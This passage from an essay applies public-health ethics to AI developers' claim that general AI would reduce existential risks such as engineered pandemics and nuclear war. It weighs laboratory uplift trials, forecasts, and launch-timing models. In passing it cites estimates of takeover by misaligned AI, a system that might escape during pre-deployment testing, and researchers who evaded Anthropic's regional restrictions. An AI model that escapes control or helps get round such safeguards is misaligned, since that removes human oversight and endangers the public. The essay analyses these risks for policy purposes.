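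Gain-of-function research on dangerous viruses is a closer precedent. It makes pathogens spread more easily or cause worse disease, usually to help people prepare for natural pandemics. In studies published in 2012, scientists created strains of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Supporters expected better surveillance and vaccines, while critics feared an accident or a weapon that could kill millions. The US government paused funding for some of this research in 2014, and the National Institutes of Health commissioned an ethical analysis from the bioethicist Michael Selgelid.

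*Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid, 2016) suggests that imposing a risk on people could count as infringing their liberty, as quarantine does. If so, the principles that govern quarantine may apply fairly directly to risky research. The argument for such research closely resembles the risk-reduction claim, since in both cases a few experts propose to create one danger to reduce others. However, Selgelid was advising a government on what to fund, so a public body would make the decision. He notes that scientists could still carry out a study with private money if the government refused to pay for it, which is roughly the position of an AI developer.

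### A company without a mandate

Childress and colleagues distinguish three senses of "public". The *numerical public* is the target population, in which each person counts as one. The *political public* is what people do collectively through government. The *communal public* covers all forms of social and community action that affect health, including work that people organise outside government and pay for privately.

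The framework also applies to private bodies. Childress and colleagues say that people who act privately often have more freedom than a government, because they don't have to justify their actions to the political public. They must still respect autonomy, liberty and privacy, and disclose their conflicts of interest.

The paper doesn't discuss private bodies whose work could endanger everyone, and the case for giving them extra freedom looks weak. A charity that offers free vaccinations can reasonably answer to fewer people than a government that requires them, because anyone can refuse the charity's offer. Nobody can refuse the transition risk, so a developer acts more like the government than the charity when it imposes that risk.

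If a developer's reason for taking a risk is the public's safety, the public has a strong claim to hear the case and question it. A developer could object that governments owe citizens public reasons because they act in the citizens' name, whereas a company acts in its own. This objection might work for a company that only wanted to make money, but it fits badly with the risk-reduction claim, which justifies the company's work by the protection it would give humanity.

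The opposite worry is that the conditions do too little to restrict who may act. Suppose a man locks his neighbour in a spare room because she has infectious tuberculosis and refuses treatment. Even if the detention were effective, proportionate, necessary and as mild as possible, and he explained it publicly, it would still be kidnapping. A health department may detain her only because the law gives it that power. Childress and colleagues base government's special role in public health partly on its legal powers and its responsibility to protect the public.

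The five conditions help to judge whether a body is using its authority well, but they don't give it that authority. Disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't either, so a developer could tell everyone exactly how much money its founders expect to make and still have no right to impose the risk. A legislature could supply some of that authority, at least for the people it represents, by licensing the work and giving a regulator the power to stop it.

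### One country's framework and a global risk

Childress and colleagues wrote only for the United States, but they thought the nine moral considerations arguably had support in other societies too. Later writers have applied the conditions in other countries. *Ethical aspects of directly observed treatment for tuberculosis*, for instance, uses them in a cross-cultural comparison. Their American origin is therefore a weak reason to reject them.

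Public justification is harder to apply to a private company. The 2002 paper calls for agencies to give reasons that fit the social contract of "a liberal, pluralistic democracy", and the world as a whole has no such contract. A developer in California might persuade most Americans and still owe an explanation to people in Lagos or Jakarta, who have no vote over the company or its regulators. Selgelid faced the same problem with virus research, since a virus that escaped from an American laboratory could kill people anywhere. He argued that whether the research is acceptable depends partly on how far other countries accept it, and that governments should consult and negotiate with one another as far as feasible. This lets foreign governments influence the decision but not block it, and it helps people only if their governments represent them.

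The numerical public, meaning the population whose benefits and risks are counted, is also larger for general AI. A vaccination campaign might count everyone in a city, while general AI affects everyone alive and arguably everyone who might live later. Childress and colleagues treat how to define a population as a question of justice. A developer that counts future people in the benefits has to count them in the risks as well.

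### Harm on both sides

Childress and colleagues offer the conditions only for conflicts between the goals of public health and other moral commitments. They mention other kinds of conflict, such as one between two ideas of justice when a health department must divide a fixed budget between vaccination and treatment. AI development partly falls outside the conditions' scope, because preventing harm is a reason both for and against building general AI.

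Proportionality already requires weighing all of a policy's good effects against all of its bad ones, so it can handle this conflict unchanged. Effectiveness needs a small clarification. If general AI lowered the risk from pandemics but raised the total risk of extinction, it would be odd to say simply that it protected people. The clearest solution is to limit effectiveness to whether general AI would reduce risks from other sources, and to count the transition risk under proportionality.

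Necessity and least infringement still apply because the developer also infringes people's autonomy and the public's right to take part in the decision. If everyone on Earth freely agreed to the risk, most of that infringement would disappear, and the decision would mostly require comparing harms. Nobody has obtained such agreement, so an alternative that avoided the risk would be less morally troubling as well as less dangerous.

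Gain-of-function policy also shows that it makes sense to look for alternatives when lives are at stake both in doing the research and in forgoing it. Selgelid holds that scientists shouldn't pursue risky research unless there is reason to think that less risky research couldn't answer the question equally well. In *Ethical and Philosophical Considerations for Gain-of-Function Policy*, Evans (2018) discusses a US health department framework that includes a principle on replacing risky experiments with alternatives. He objects that the principle doesn't account for how quite different experiments can promote the same values. The equivalent mistake with AI would be to consider only other ways of building general AI, when the aim is to reduce existential risk.

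The doctrine of double effect is an older philosophical test for acts that do both good and harm. Selgelid reports the philosopher Suzanne Uniacke's example of a driver who swerves into one pedestrian to avoid a crowd. The doctrine may permit this because the driver foresees the death without intending it, the death isn't the means of saving the crowd, and the good outweighs the harm. A well-meaning developer would easily meet the first two requirements, leaving only the question of whether the good outweighs the harm. Uniacke adds that scientists are responsible for harms they foresee and enable, and so must minimise the risks. This addition brings the doctrine much closer to the five conditions.

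### Why a consequentialist would stop at two conditions

Consequentialists judge actions only by their results, and utilitarians, the best-known consequentialists, judge them by everyone's well-being. The 2002 paper's footnote on necessity is meant to rule out the view that effectiveness and proportionality are enough to justify a policy. On that view, a policy that did more good than harm would be justified even if a gentler one would have worked as well.

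A utilitarian can fairly reply that anyone who wants the best available result has to compare alternatives. If incentives cure as many tuberculosis patients as detention and leave them happier, a utilitarian will also choose incentives, so the necessity condition adds little here. The deeper disagreement is that a utilitarian counts a lack of consent only for its effects, such as fear or lost trust, while Childress and colleagues also count the infringement itself.

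A utilitarian may also reject the distinction between causing a harm and failing to prevent one. In *Utilitarianism and the pandemic*, Savulescu, Persson and Wilkinson (2020) assume for their discussion of Covid-19 that this difference doesn't matter morally. On that assumption, a developer that delays general AI is as responsible for the disasters it could have prevented as a hasty one is for the disaster it causes. Savulescu and colleagues don't claim that utilitarianism is the only relevant theory, but they want societies that depart from it to know what they lose by doing so. That is reasonable, and insisting on consent could mean many more years of background risk.

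Consequentialism gives developers less freedom than they might hope. The philosopher Richard Hare thought people should follow simple moral rules in everyday life and calculate consequences when they have time and good information. His ideal calculator knew every outcome. A developer has a financial stake in the answer and no reliable estimate of the risk, so a rule requiring outside approval could easily produce better results than its own calculations. *In the name of the greater good?* describes a moderate utilitarianism of this sort, in which individual rights serve the overall good and protect small groups from majorities.

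Cameron, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of selective restriction of liberty in a pandemic*, criticise the rule of choosing the least restrictive alternative, because tighter restrictions often do more good. They discuss a model in which sharply reducing the social contacts of people over 50 cut projected Covid-19 deaths in the UK from about 470,000 with no restrictions to 47,000. They also consider the burden on each person whose liberty is restricted, and they add a separate test for equality because they think consequentialist calculations don't adequately protect it. Applying a similar check to general AI would mean considering whether the transition risk was a small burden on each person exposed, which a 10% chance of death, the figure used earlier for illustration, is not.

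### Must a developer pass all five?

Allen and Selgelid read the conditions as strict requirements and compare them to the needs of a plant, which dies without water however much sunlight it gets. Childress and colleagues deny having an algorithm, but that is compatible with this reading, because a requirement can be strict even if deciding whether someone has met it takes judgement. Jurors, for example, must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, though they have no formula for what counts as one.

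Allen and Selgelid nevertheless think strict requirements are a flaw in the framework. Evidence and benefit come in degrees, and it is hard to say exactly how likely an outcome must be before "probably" applies. They suggest scoring a policy by how well it meets each condition, so that a strong result on one can make up for a weak result on another. Selgelid's framework for virus research works this way.

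Grill and Dawson (2015), in *Ethical Frameworks in Public Health Decision-Making*, object to treating health as the goal and liberty as a constraint on it. They would give all the values the same status and rank the available options. They mainly criticize a later version of the framework by Childress and Ruth Bernheim, but they expect similar trouble for any framework that turns values into constraints. If quarantining 100,000 people has an 80% chance of containing an outbreak and quarantining 500,000 has a 90% chance, whether the larger quarantine is "necessary" depends on how ambitious the goal is. A developer could similarly make general AI count as "necessary" by setting a target for risk reduction so high that only general AI could reach it.

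These are good criticisms of the conditions as a tool for ordinary health policy. The scoring approach is riskier for existential claims, because the supposed benefit is so large that it could outweigh almost any failure to consult or explain. A developer could then justify its work by the size of the promised benefit alone, which the footnote was meant to prevent. It is safer to require a minimum on every condition and let degrees matter above that. Setting the minimum will be partly a matter of judgement, and *The ethics of community water fluoridation* rightly warns against applying such frameworks rigidly and simplistically.

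### Applying the conditions to developers and governments

A government that restricted AI would have to meet the same five conditions. A ban would infringe the liberty of researchers and companies and might delay cures. The government would have to show that the ban would probably work even if other countries kept developing AI, that its benefits outweighed these losses, and that no milder measure, such as licensing, would do as well. It would also have to keep the ban as narrow as possible and explain it to the people affected. Selgelid thinks censoring research requires stronger grounds than ending its funding, and by the same logic a government could justify withdrawing AI subsidies more easily than outlawing the work. Showing that a particular ban fails these conditions wouldn't justify a developer's project, because both could fail.

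Effectiveness, proportionality, necessity and least infringement apply to a private developer as they do to a health agency, because they depend on an action's effects and the available alternatives, not on who is acting. The fifth condition, public justification, has to reach people in every country, including those whose governments don't represent them. Failing any of the five would count decisively against the developer's risk-reduction claim. The developer also needs a mandate, which the 2002 conditions don't mention, so meeting all five wouldn't settle whether it had the right to act on that claim.

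## Effectiveness of general AI against other existential risks

The effectiveness condition requires a developer to show that general AI "will probably" reduce existential risks from sources other than AI. A capable system doesn't by itself make the world safer, even when transition risk is left to the proportionality condition.

### From a capable system to lower risk

General AI can protect against another existential risk only if four conditions hold. The system must stay under human control. Someone with enough money and authority must use it for protection. The protection must work in hospitals and cities as well as on a computer, and it must be ready before the disaster. Any one condition could fail even if the others held, so all four together are less likely than any one alone.

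An AI system might design a cheap filter that removes viruses from indoor air, but nobody would be safer until factories had made the filters and schools and offices had installed them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. But they expect slower gains in fields that need long or expensive experiments, such as drug development. Institutions also cause delays. US regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid-19 vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law required 15 days' public notice.

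MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect some dangers to appear before an aligned superintelligence exists to deal with them, so the timing of general AI's benefits matters as much as their size.

### Engineered pandemics

AI could help prevent or contain an engineered pandemic. Companies that sell synthetic DNA could use AI to recognise dangerous orders, health agencies could use it to spot an unfamiliar pathogen in sewage or hospital samples, and drug companies could use it to design vaccines. The National (2026) quotes Anthropic's prediction that AI will lead to "the rapid development of many new medical treatments".

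An online essay, *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* (2026), argues that nobody today can make a pathogen that would kill everyone, but that AI will speed up biology as a whole and so produce the knowledge needed to make one. According to the essay, a model that refused every dangerous request wouldn't prevent this, because a malicious scientist could still build on the general advances. If AI packed a century of progress into ten years, he might have the knowledge he needed by 2036. The essay also argues that AI could remove the danger only by controlling what everyone does with biology, which would mean controlling society.

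According to the Bulgarian news site Fakti.bg, Sam Altman told Axios that AI models would help cure a number of diseases, but also that the risk of terrorist groups using them to create new pathogens would soon no longer be theoretical.

The claim about timing is the stronger half of the essay's argument. The essay concedes that biological risk in 2036 with AI might be no higher than in 2126 without it, so AI may only bring forward a danger that was coming anyway. But governments would then have ten years to prepare instead of a hundred, and many preparations, such as passing laws and refitting buildings, are slow.

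The essay is less convincing when it dismisses the balance between attack and defence on the grounds that AI would raise the ability to make an extinction-level pathogen from about zero to something above zero. The risk also depends on whether anyone tries and whether the defences hold, so good defences could keep it low. One reader compared biology to cybersecurity, where a model that finds software flaws does little harm if defenders get it first and repair the flaws. This comparison is only partly reassuring, because a company can send a software repair to millions of computers overnight, while vaccinating millions of people takes months.

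Another reader doubted that the starting point was zero and guessed that states with about $100 million to spend have had this ability for decades. The reader also complained that, even after Covid-19, the United States had mostly failed to invest in air filtering and sewage monitoring. If so, the problem is a lack of will to use protective technology, which a better inventor would not fix.

### The laboratory trial

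*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) provides the best direct evidence on whether AI makes dangerous biology easier. The trial randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either the internet and leading AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety classifiers switched off.

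Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants attempted five tasks that together model building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions. The main test was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance.

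AI may still have helped. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Few people in either group finished, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of completing the core tasks. Active Site, which ran the trial, writes in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that the result gives it "some confidence there was not a large effect", and the data don't support a much stronger conclusion.

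Many people took the result to mean that novices lack "tacit knowledge", the practical skill that comes from working in a laboratory. A reanalysis by Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, partly undermines this explanation. In the original analysis, 56 people in the AI group seemed to have chosen the right DNA pieces, and 12 of them assembled the DNA correctly, a success rate of 21%. But according to the participants' notebooks, only 29 had used the right pieces and method in their last attempt. The success rate at the hands-on stage could therefore have been as high as 41%. Bad advice from the models explains some of the failures, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes.

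Models already help novices much more with biology problems on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. The critical commentary *Novice Uplift?* points out that accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, so most answers were still wrong.

The trial also tested only some of the steps needed to make a weapon. Its organisers supplied the materials, and participants did not have to design a new pathogen or combine the tasks into one project. Making a pathogen that threatened human survival would probably take far more expertise than a novice could get from a chatbot. For existential risk, how much AI helps people who are already skilled may matter more.

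### Misuse by trained scientists

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to McPhillips of CNN, it describes five biological cases and about 35 separate research efforts with potentially concerning activity in a 30-day period. In one case, researchers planned experiments with mutations that could help a dangerous bird flu virus adapt to mammals, according to Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, which cites The Guardian.

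These researchers evaded Anthropic's regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. That purpose remains unclear, since legitimate gain-of-function research can look much like weapons work. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that Anthropic withheld the researchers' names partly because it was uncertain of their aims. None of the biological cases involved the company's most capable models.

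The cases are good evidence that trained scientists want AI's help with risky work, but weak evidence of how much it helps them. Filippa Lentzos, a specialist in science and international security at King's College London, told The Guardian that AI in such cases amplifies expertise rather than replacing it. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project by itself.

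### Forecasts of epidemics with and without AI

Several groups have tried to estimate the added risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, surveyed 77 people before the laboratory trial's results came out and 65 of them afterwards. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* uses historical cases and expert judgement to model attacks by lone terrorists.

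| Source | Event | Yearly risk at the start | Yearly risk with more capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 0.3% | 1.5% if AI matches a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test |
| Parry and colleagues | Human-caused outbreak with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage | 0.3% | 0.7% if a new laboratory trial finds that AI makes success five times as likely |
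| *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* | Epidemic caused by a lone terrorist | 0.1% | 0.6% if AI enables 10 percentage points more science and engineering undergraduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also gives significant help in a study of operational risk |

All three expect more capable AI to raise the risk, but disagree about how much. OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top virologists by April 2025, though most of the institute's participants had not expected this until after 2030. Taken literally, their answers would put the yearly risk at 1.5%. Yet when Parry and colleagues later surveyed a different group, the median was still 0.3%, and it fell to 0.2% once people learned the trial's results. The middle half of the first-round answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

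The forecasts also concern disasters far smaller than extinction. The lone-terrorist model's increase amounts to about 10,000 expected deaths a year, which implies roughly two million deaths per epidemic. A higher risk of epidemics of that size doesn't raise the risk of extinction by the same proportion.

The institute's median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, but at 0.4% if models were also secure and closed and screening of DNA orders was compulsory. Policy therefore partly determines how much AI raises the risk. A developer needs to know how far a controlled general AI would reduce the risk below its starting level, but none of these surveys covered that.

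### Defensive work so far

Developers and governments have begun to build defences with AI. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that the United Kingdom has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab will use AI to speed up work on medicines and vaccines, and will try to stop others from using AI to make weapons. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*, the company Radical Numerics says its model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection.

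Scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI to design 16 viruses that infect and kill *E. coli* bacteria. Such viruses might one day treat infections that resist antibiotics, but the work also shows that AI can help design a working virus.

These projects are a reason to think that someone would use general AI for protection, since people already use weaker systems this way. They are only early evidence that the protection would work. A budget or a company's description of its own product is little help in estimating how many people would survive a pandemic, and nobody has run a trial of AI-assisted defence to compare with the trial of AI-assisted novices.

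### Does biological safety require control over society?

If AI cannot prevent biological catastrophe without taking charge of human life, a developer would be offering to replace one existential risk with another. A permanent dictatorship by an AI or the people who controlled it could destroy humanity's prospects without killing anyone.

The essay's argument is sound if the goal is to eliminate the risk, because anyone free to do advanced biology can misuse it. But the risk-reduction claim requires only that the risk be lowered, and governments already limit access to nuclear weapons materials without controlling everyone's life. One reader of the essay suggested steering AI towards narrow uses, such as systems that monitor only biological hazards, with checks on the people who run them.

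The worry comes back if the weapon becomes easy to make. Suppose 10,000 people had the skill to make an extinction-level pathogen and each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of trying in a given year. There would be one attempt every ten years on average. To cut the yearly risk to 0.01% by policing alone, authorities would have to stop 99.9% of attempts, which would probably require watching every biologist closely.

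Physical defences could resolve the dilemma. If clean indoor air, protective equipment and rapid vaccines made even the worst pandemic survivable, the authorities wouldn't have to catch every attacker. The claim about control therefore depends on how well those defences could work against a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. Until somebody knows that, the claim remains uncertain, whether it appears in the essay or comes from a developer.

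### Nuclear war

The essay calls synthetic biology the biggest extinction risk other than AI, but many forecasters have ranked it lower. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports on a 2022 tournament in which 169 people estimated existential risks. Both the experts and the generalists thought biology less likely than AI or nuclear weapons to cause a catastrophe or extinction. A general AI that ended pandemics but did not reduce nuclear risk might remove only a small part of the background risk.

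AI would have to reduce the risk from nuclear weapons mainly by influencing people's decisions. It could help officers recognise a false alarm by comparing a missile warning with many other sources of information. It could also help rival states detect cheating on an arms agreement. Even if leaders trusted the system, they would need enough time to use its output.

Rapid progress might take that time away. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times faster. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would choose his response in 20 minutes. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Good AI advisers might compensate for some of the lost time, but human brains and political procedures would still limit how fast leaders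 could decide.

General AI might also give states new reasons to strike. A government that expected its rival to gain a decisive military advantage might attack before that happened. If AI made it easy to find submarines, nuclear powers would worry about losing the weapons they rely on for retaliation, and might be tempted to use them early in a crisis. Both these arguments and the hopeful ones depend on predictions about how leaders would behave. Researchers can't test those predictions in randomised trials, so a developer has less evidence to offer about nuclear war than about pandemics.

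### Thorstad's challenge

The benefits of general AI also depend on how long they last. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that a much safer period will follow the "time of perils" that Aschenbrenner describes. Riley Harris summarises his argument in *High risk, low reward*, which starts from a simple model. Suppose every century that humanity survives has the same value, *v*, and each carries the same extinction risk, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

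*v*(1 − *r*) / *r*.

Removing this century's risk but leaving all later risks in place would raise the value to *v* / *r*. The gain is exactly *v*, or one century's worth, however large the risk was. Safety for a single century is valuable, but securing the vast future that makes extinction seem so much worse than other disasters would take a lasting fall in risk.

Thorstad considers three reasons to expect existential risk to fall. People may grow wiser, but he finds no precise version of this argument compelling. They may settle other planets, but that offers little protection from bioterrorism or misaligned AI. He takes Aschenbrenner's argument from economic growth most seriously. Aschenbrenner's model assumes that risk comes from consumption, but Thorstad replies that the worst risks probably come from new technology, and that extra spending on safety may not be enough to contain them.

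Thorstad mentions general AI only in a footnote. One reader of the summary objected that general AI is the main reason people believe in a time of perils, and that his argument therefore fails to address it. Another thought he was right to leave it out, because the idea that an aligned AI will fix everything forever is "severely unproven". Thorstad hasn't shown that general AI couldn't bring lasting safety, but developers can't assume that it will. If new technology is the source of the worst risks, an AI that speeds up technology might keep creating new risks after it had dealt with pandemics.

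### How long could the dangerous interim last?

For a rough calculation, suppose, as before, that the background risk is 0.1% a year, or about 5% over 50 years. General AI doubles it to 0.2% a year during an interim before any protection is in place. There is then a 75% chance that people use the system for protection and, if they do, a 60% chance that the protection works. The background risk therefore has a 45% chance of falling to 0.01% a year. Otherwise, the risk returns to 0.1% a year.

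After the interim, the average yearly risk is 0.45 × 0.01% + 0.55 × 0.1%, or 0.0595%. Simply adding up the yearly risks is accurate enough for numbers this small. If the interim lasts *T* years, the total over 50 years, in per cent, is

0.2*T* + 0.0595(50 − *T*).

General AI reduces the total risk to about 4.4% if the interim lasts 10 years, but increases it to about 5.8% if the interim lasts 20 years. The risk is the same with or without general AI if the interim lasts about 14 years. These totals exclude transition risk.

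With a 10-year interim, the total risk is 2.4% if the protection succeeds and 6% if it fails, and failure is more likely. General AI would therefore probably increase the risk, even though it would reduce it on average. Whether it "will probably protect" people depends on how one reads the phrase. A developer can reasonably rely on the average, since people often take precautions that are unlikely to be needed, but this doesn't fit the literal wording of the 2002 condition.

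Other assumptions change the result more. If AI tripled the background risk during the interim, the break-even point would fall to about 8 years. With the original doubling but a 100-year period, it would rise to about 29 years, because there would be more time to benefit from the protection. Thorstad's doubt also affects the result. If successful protection lasted only 20 years before the risk returned to 0.1%, even a 10-year interim would bring the 50-year total to about 5.2%.

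It is also generous to assume that the risk returns to its old level if protection fails, since people would still know how to make a pathogen. If the risk stayed at 0.2%, a 10-year interim would give about 6.6%.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A new laboratory trial with current models would help measure the danger in the meantime. It should include trained scientists as well as novices, and enough participants to detect a doubling of the success rate. The forecasters whom Parry and colleagues surveyed expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 trial and 11% in 2030. Much higher completion rates would suggest that the danger was growing faster than the forecasters thought.

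AI's defensive uses need the same kind of test. Researchers could give two teams a harmless stand-in for an unknown pathogen, let only one team use AI, and measure how long each took to identify it, design a vaccine and produce enough for a city. For nuclear risk, officers could judge simulated missile warnings with and without AI advice, although success in an exercise wouldn't prove that rival governments would trust the system in a crisis. A developer could also make binding commitments to spend money and computing power on protection, which would be better evidence of how its AI will be used than a mission statement.

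The length of the interim is harder to measure in advance. Developers could at least publish their estimates of its length and of the protection they expect at the end, and let outside forecasters challenge both. So far, the evidence that AI might increase the danger includes a randomised trial and several surveys, while the evidence that general AI would reduce it consists mostly of plans, early projects and predictions. Developers can describe a believable way for general AI to lower existential risk, but they have not shown that it is likely to.

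## Proportionality of the benefit to the risk imposed

Even if a developer could show that general AI would probably reduce other existential risks, the reduction would still have to outweigh the transition risk and the infringements of autonomy and fairness involved in imposing that risk. Calculations of how much AI risk is worth accepting range from about 1% to 97%, mostly because they include different benefits.

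### Where the 97% comes from

In Bostrom's simplest model, a successful launch raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, because everyone's risk of death stays at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone, it is still worthwhile on average when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

To state the same result in terms of yearly mortality, let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death without superintelligence and *m*₁ the risk after a successful launch. If the quality of life stays the same, launching raises life expectancy when *x* < 1 − *m*₁/*m*₀. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a yearly risk of 2.5%, and one of 1,400 years to about 0.07%.

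Very little of this fall in mortality comes from preventing existential catastrophes. Suppose the background risk of such catastrophes makes up 0.1 percentage points of the 2.5%. If general AI removed only that part, mortality would fall to 2.4% and life expectancy would rise from 40 years to 41.7. The highest acceptable risk would then be 1 − 2.4/2.5, or 4%. Bostrom also considers a case in which success adds only 20 years of life, where the highest acceptable risk is 33%.

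The economist Charles Jones found a similar pattern when he asked how much existential risk people should accept in return for much faster economic growth. He calculated 33% if an extra dollar loses value fairly slowly as people get richer, but 2% or less under more cautious assumptions. If AI also halved death rates, even very cautious people would accept about 25%, because a lower chance of dying from cancer directly offsets a higher chance of dying from AI, while extra consumption matters less to people who are already rich.

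A developer may count longer lives as a benefit, but it then needs evidence that its AI would halt ageing. If it relies only on the claim that AI would reduce risk, it can justify a risk of about 4% to people now alive, and only if general AI removes the whole background risk.

### How long to wait

Binder's timing rule, introduced earlier, is to wait until the chance of a safe launch is growing no faster, in proportion, than the yearly background risk, *h*. Suppose safety research reduces the transition risk, *p*, at a constant proportional rate *s*. The chance of a safe launch then grows at the rate *sp*/(1 − *p*), so the best moment to launch is when

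*p*/(1 − *p*) = *h*/*s*.

With a background risk of 0.1% a year and safety progress of 10% a year, the right-hand side is 0.01, so the developer should launch when *p* has fallen to about 1%. If *p* starts at 10%, that takes about 23 years. The chance of surviving both the wait and the launch is then 96.7%, compared with 90% for launching immediately.

Faster safety research shortens the best wait. If *p* halved each year, the best wait would be about 8 years. Very slow research also shortens it, because waiting reduces the risk so little. If *p* fell by 1% a year, the best wait would be about 10 years, and the risk at launch would be 9%. Launching immediately at a 10% risk would be best only if *p* fell by less than 0.9% a year or, with *p* falling by 10% a year, if the background risk were above 1.1% a year.

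Bostrom's timing model maximises the expected remaining years of people now alive. In his model, the best moment to launch is when

*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *s*).

If safety improves by 10% a year and success brings a cure for ageing, the formula gives a launch threshold of about 19% risk, so a developer facing a 10% risk should launch at once. If success removes only the background risk, the threshold falls to 0.8%, and the same developer should wait about 25 years. That is close to Binder's answer, even though Bostrom counts only people now alive. Whether to hurry therefore depends much more on the prospect of halting ageing than on whether future generations count.

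In Bostrom's refinements of his model, valuing future years less tends to favour a later launch, as does aversion to gambling with one's remaining years. A better life after success favours an earlier launch. The best delay in his model is a few years at most, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is neither very fast nor very slow.

In a more detailed version, safety research goes fastest just after general AI exists, when researchers can study the real system. He therefore suggests building it quickly and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment, with the length of the pause depending on test results. This plan depends on the developer's ability to control the system before it is deployed. If the system could escape during testing, much of the transition risk would arrive before the pause began.

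### Is standing still dangerous?

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) points out that delaying AI also leaves humanity exposed to one-off risks from other new technologies. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) makes a broader case against halting technological growth. It includes the effect of wealth on safety, which Aschenbrenner had already described, and adds that new technology can provide solutions to existing dangers. It finds that the risk-minimising rate of technological growth is typically positive and may be high.

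This is a good argument against halting technology altogether, but their result concerns technological growth in general. A society could keep developing vaccines and clean energy while it delayed general AI. In their 2024 version, they also recognise that acceleration can raise overall risk if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration is itself dangerous. In a passage that *Strategy* (2026) quotes, they explain that transition risk rises with speed if doubling the rate of experimentation more than doubles the danger per year. That could easily be true of AI, since a faster race leaves researchers less time to understand one model before they train the next.

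### Estimates of AI risk and other risks

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. He attributed about ten percentage points of this to AI that does not share human goals. Risks other than AI account for the remaining seven points or so, including about three for engineered pandemics. Those seven points are equivalent to about 0.07% a year, slightly below the 0.1% used in the examples above.

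Even this may be too high. Ord's book cites estimates of the smallest population that could recover from a catastrophe, and the larger estimates are around 7,000 people. To leave fewer survivors than that, a pandemic would have to kill more than 99.9999% of humanity, including people in remote places and those with some natural immunity. Without the three percentage points Ord assigns to engineered pandemics, the background risk would be only about 0.04% a year.

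Published figures for AI risk vary widely and measure different things. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, reports that surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%, and that in 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses 15%, based on large surveys of experts. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, uses 75% in an example where developers advance at full speed.

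Two other recent results are easy to misread as estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI. In February 2026, 59 people attending a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 from any cause, not just AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median probability of a major AI disaster by 2050 of 62% among experts and 70% among superforecasters, who have strong forecasting records. A disaster counted as major at 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage, so these forecasts are almost no help in estimating the risk of extinction.

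The table treats each estimate of AI risk as the transition risk of launching today. It assumes safety progress of 10% a year and a background risk of 0.07% a year, which general AI would eliminate.

| Transition risk | Source of the estimate | Years of background risk that equal it | Best wait before launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Lower median in researcher surveys | 73 | 20 years |
| 10% | Ord; higher median in researcher surveys | 150 | 27 years |
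| 15% | *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* | 230 | 31 years |
| 25% | Samotsvety | 410 | 36 years |
| 75% | AI Futures Project | 2,000 | 47 years |

On all these estimates, launching today is better for humanity's long-run survival than never launching, provided people would otherwise face the background risk for long enough, but waiting is better than either. Even with a transition risk of 5%, launching immediately would be the best choice only if the background risk were above 0.5% a year, about seven times the figure derived from Ord. An immediate launch would also leave people now alive worse off, because removing a background risk of 0.07% a year would justify a transition risk of only 2.8% for them.

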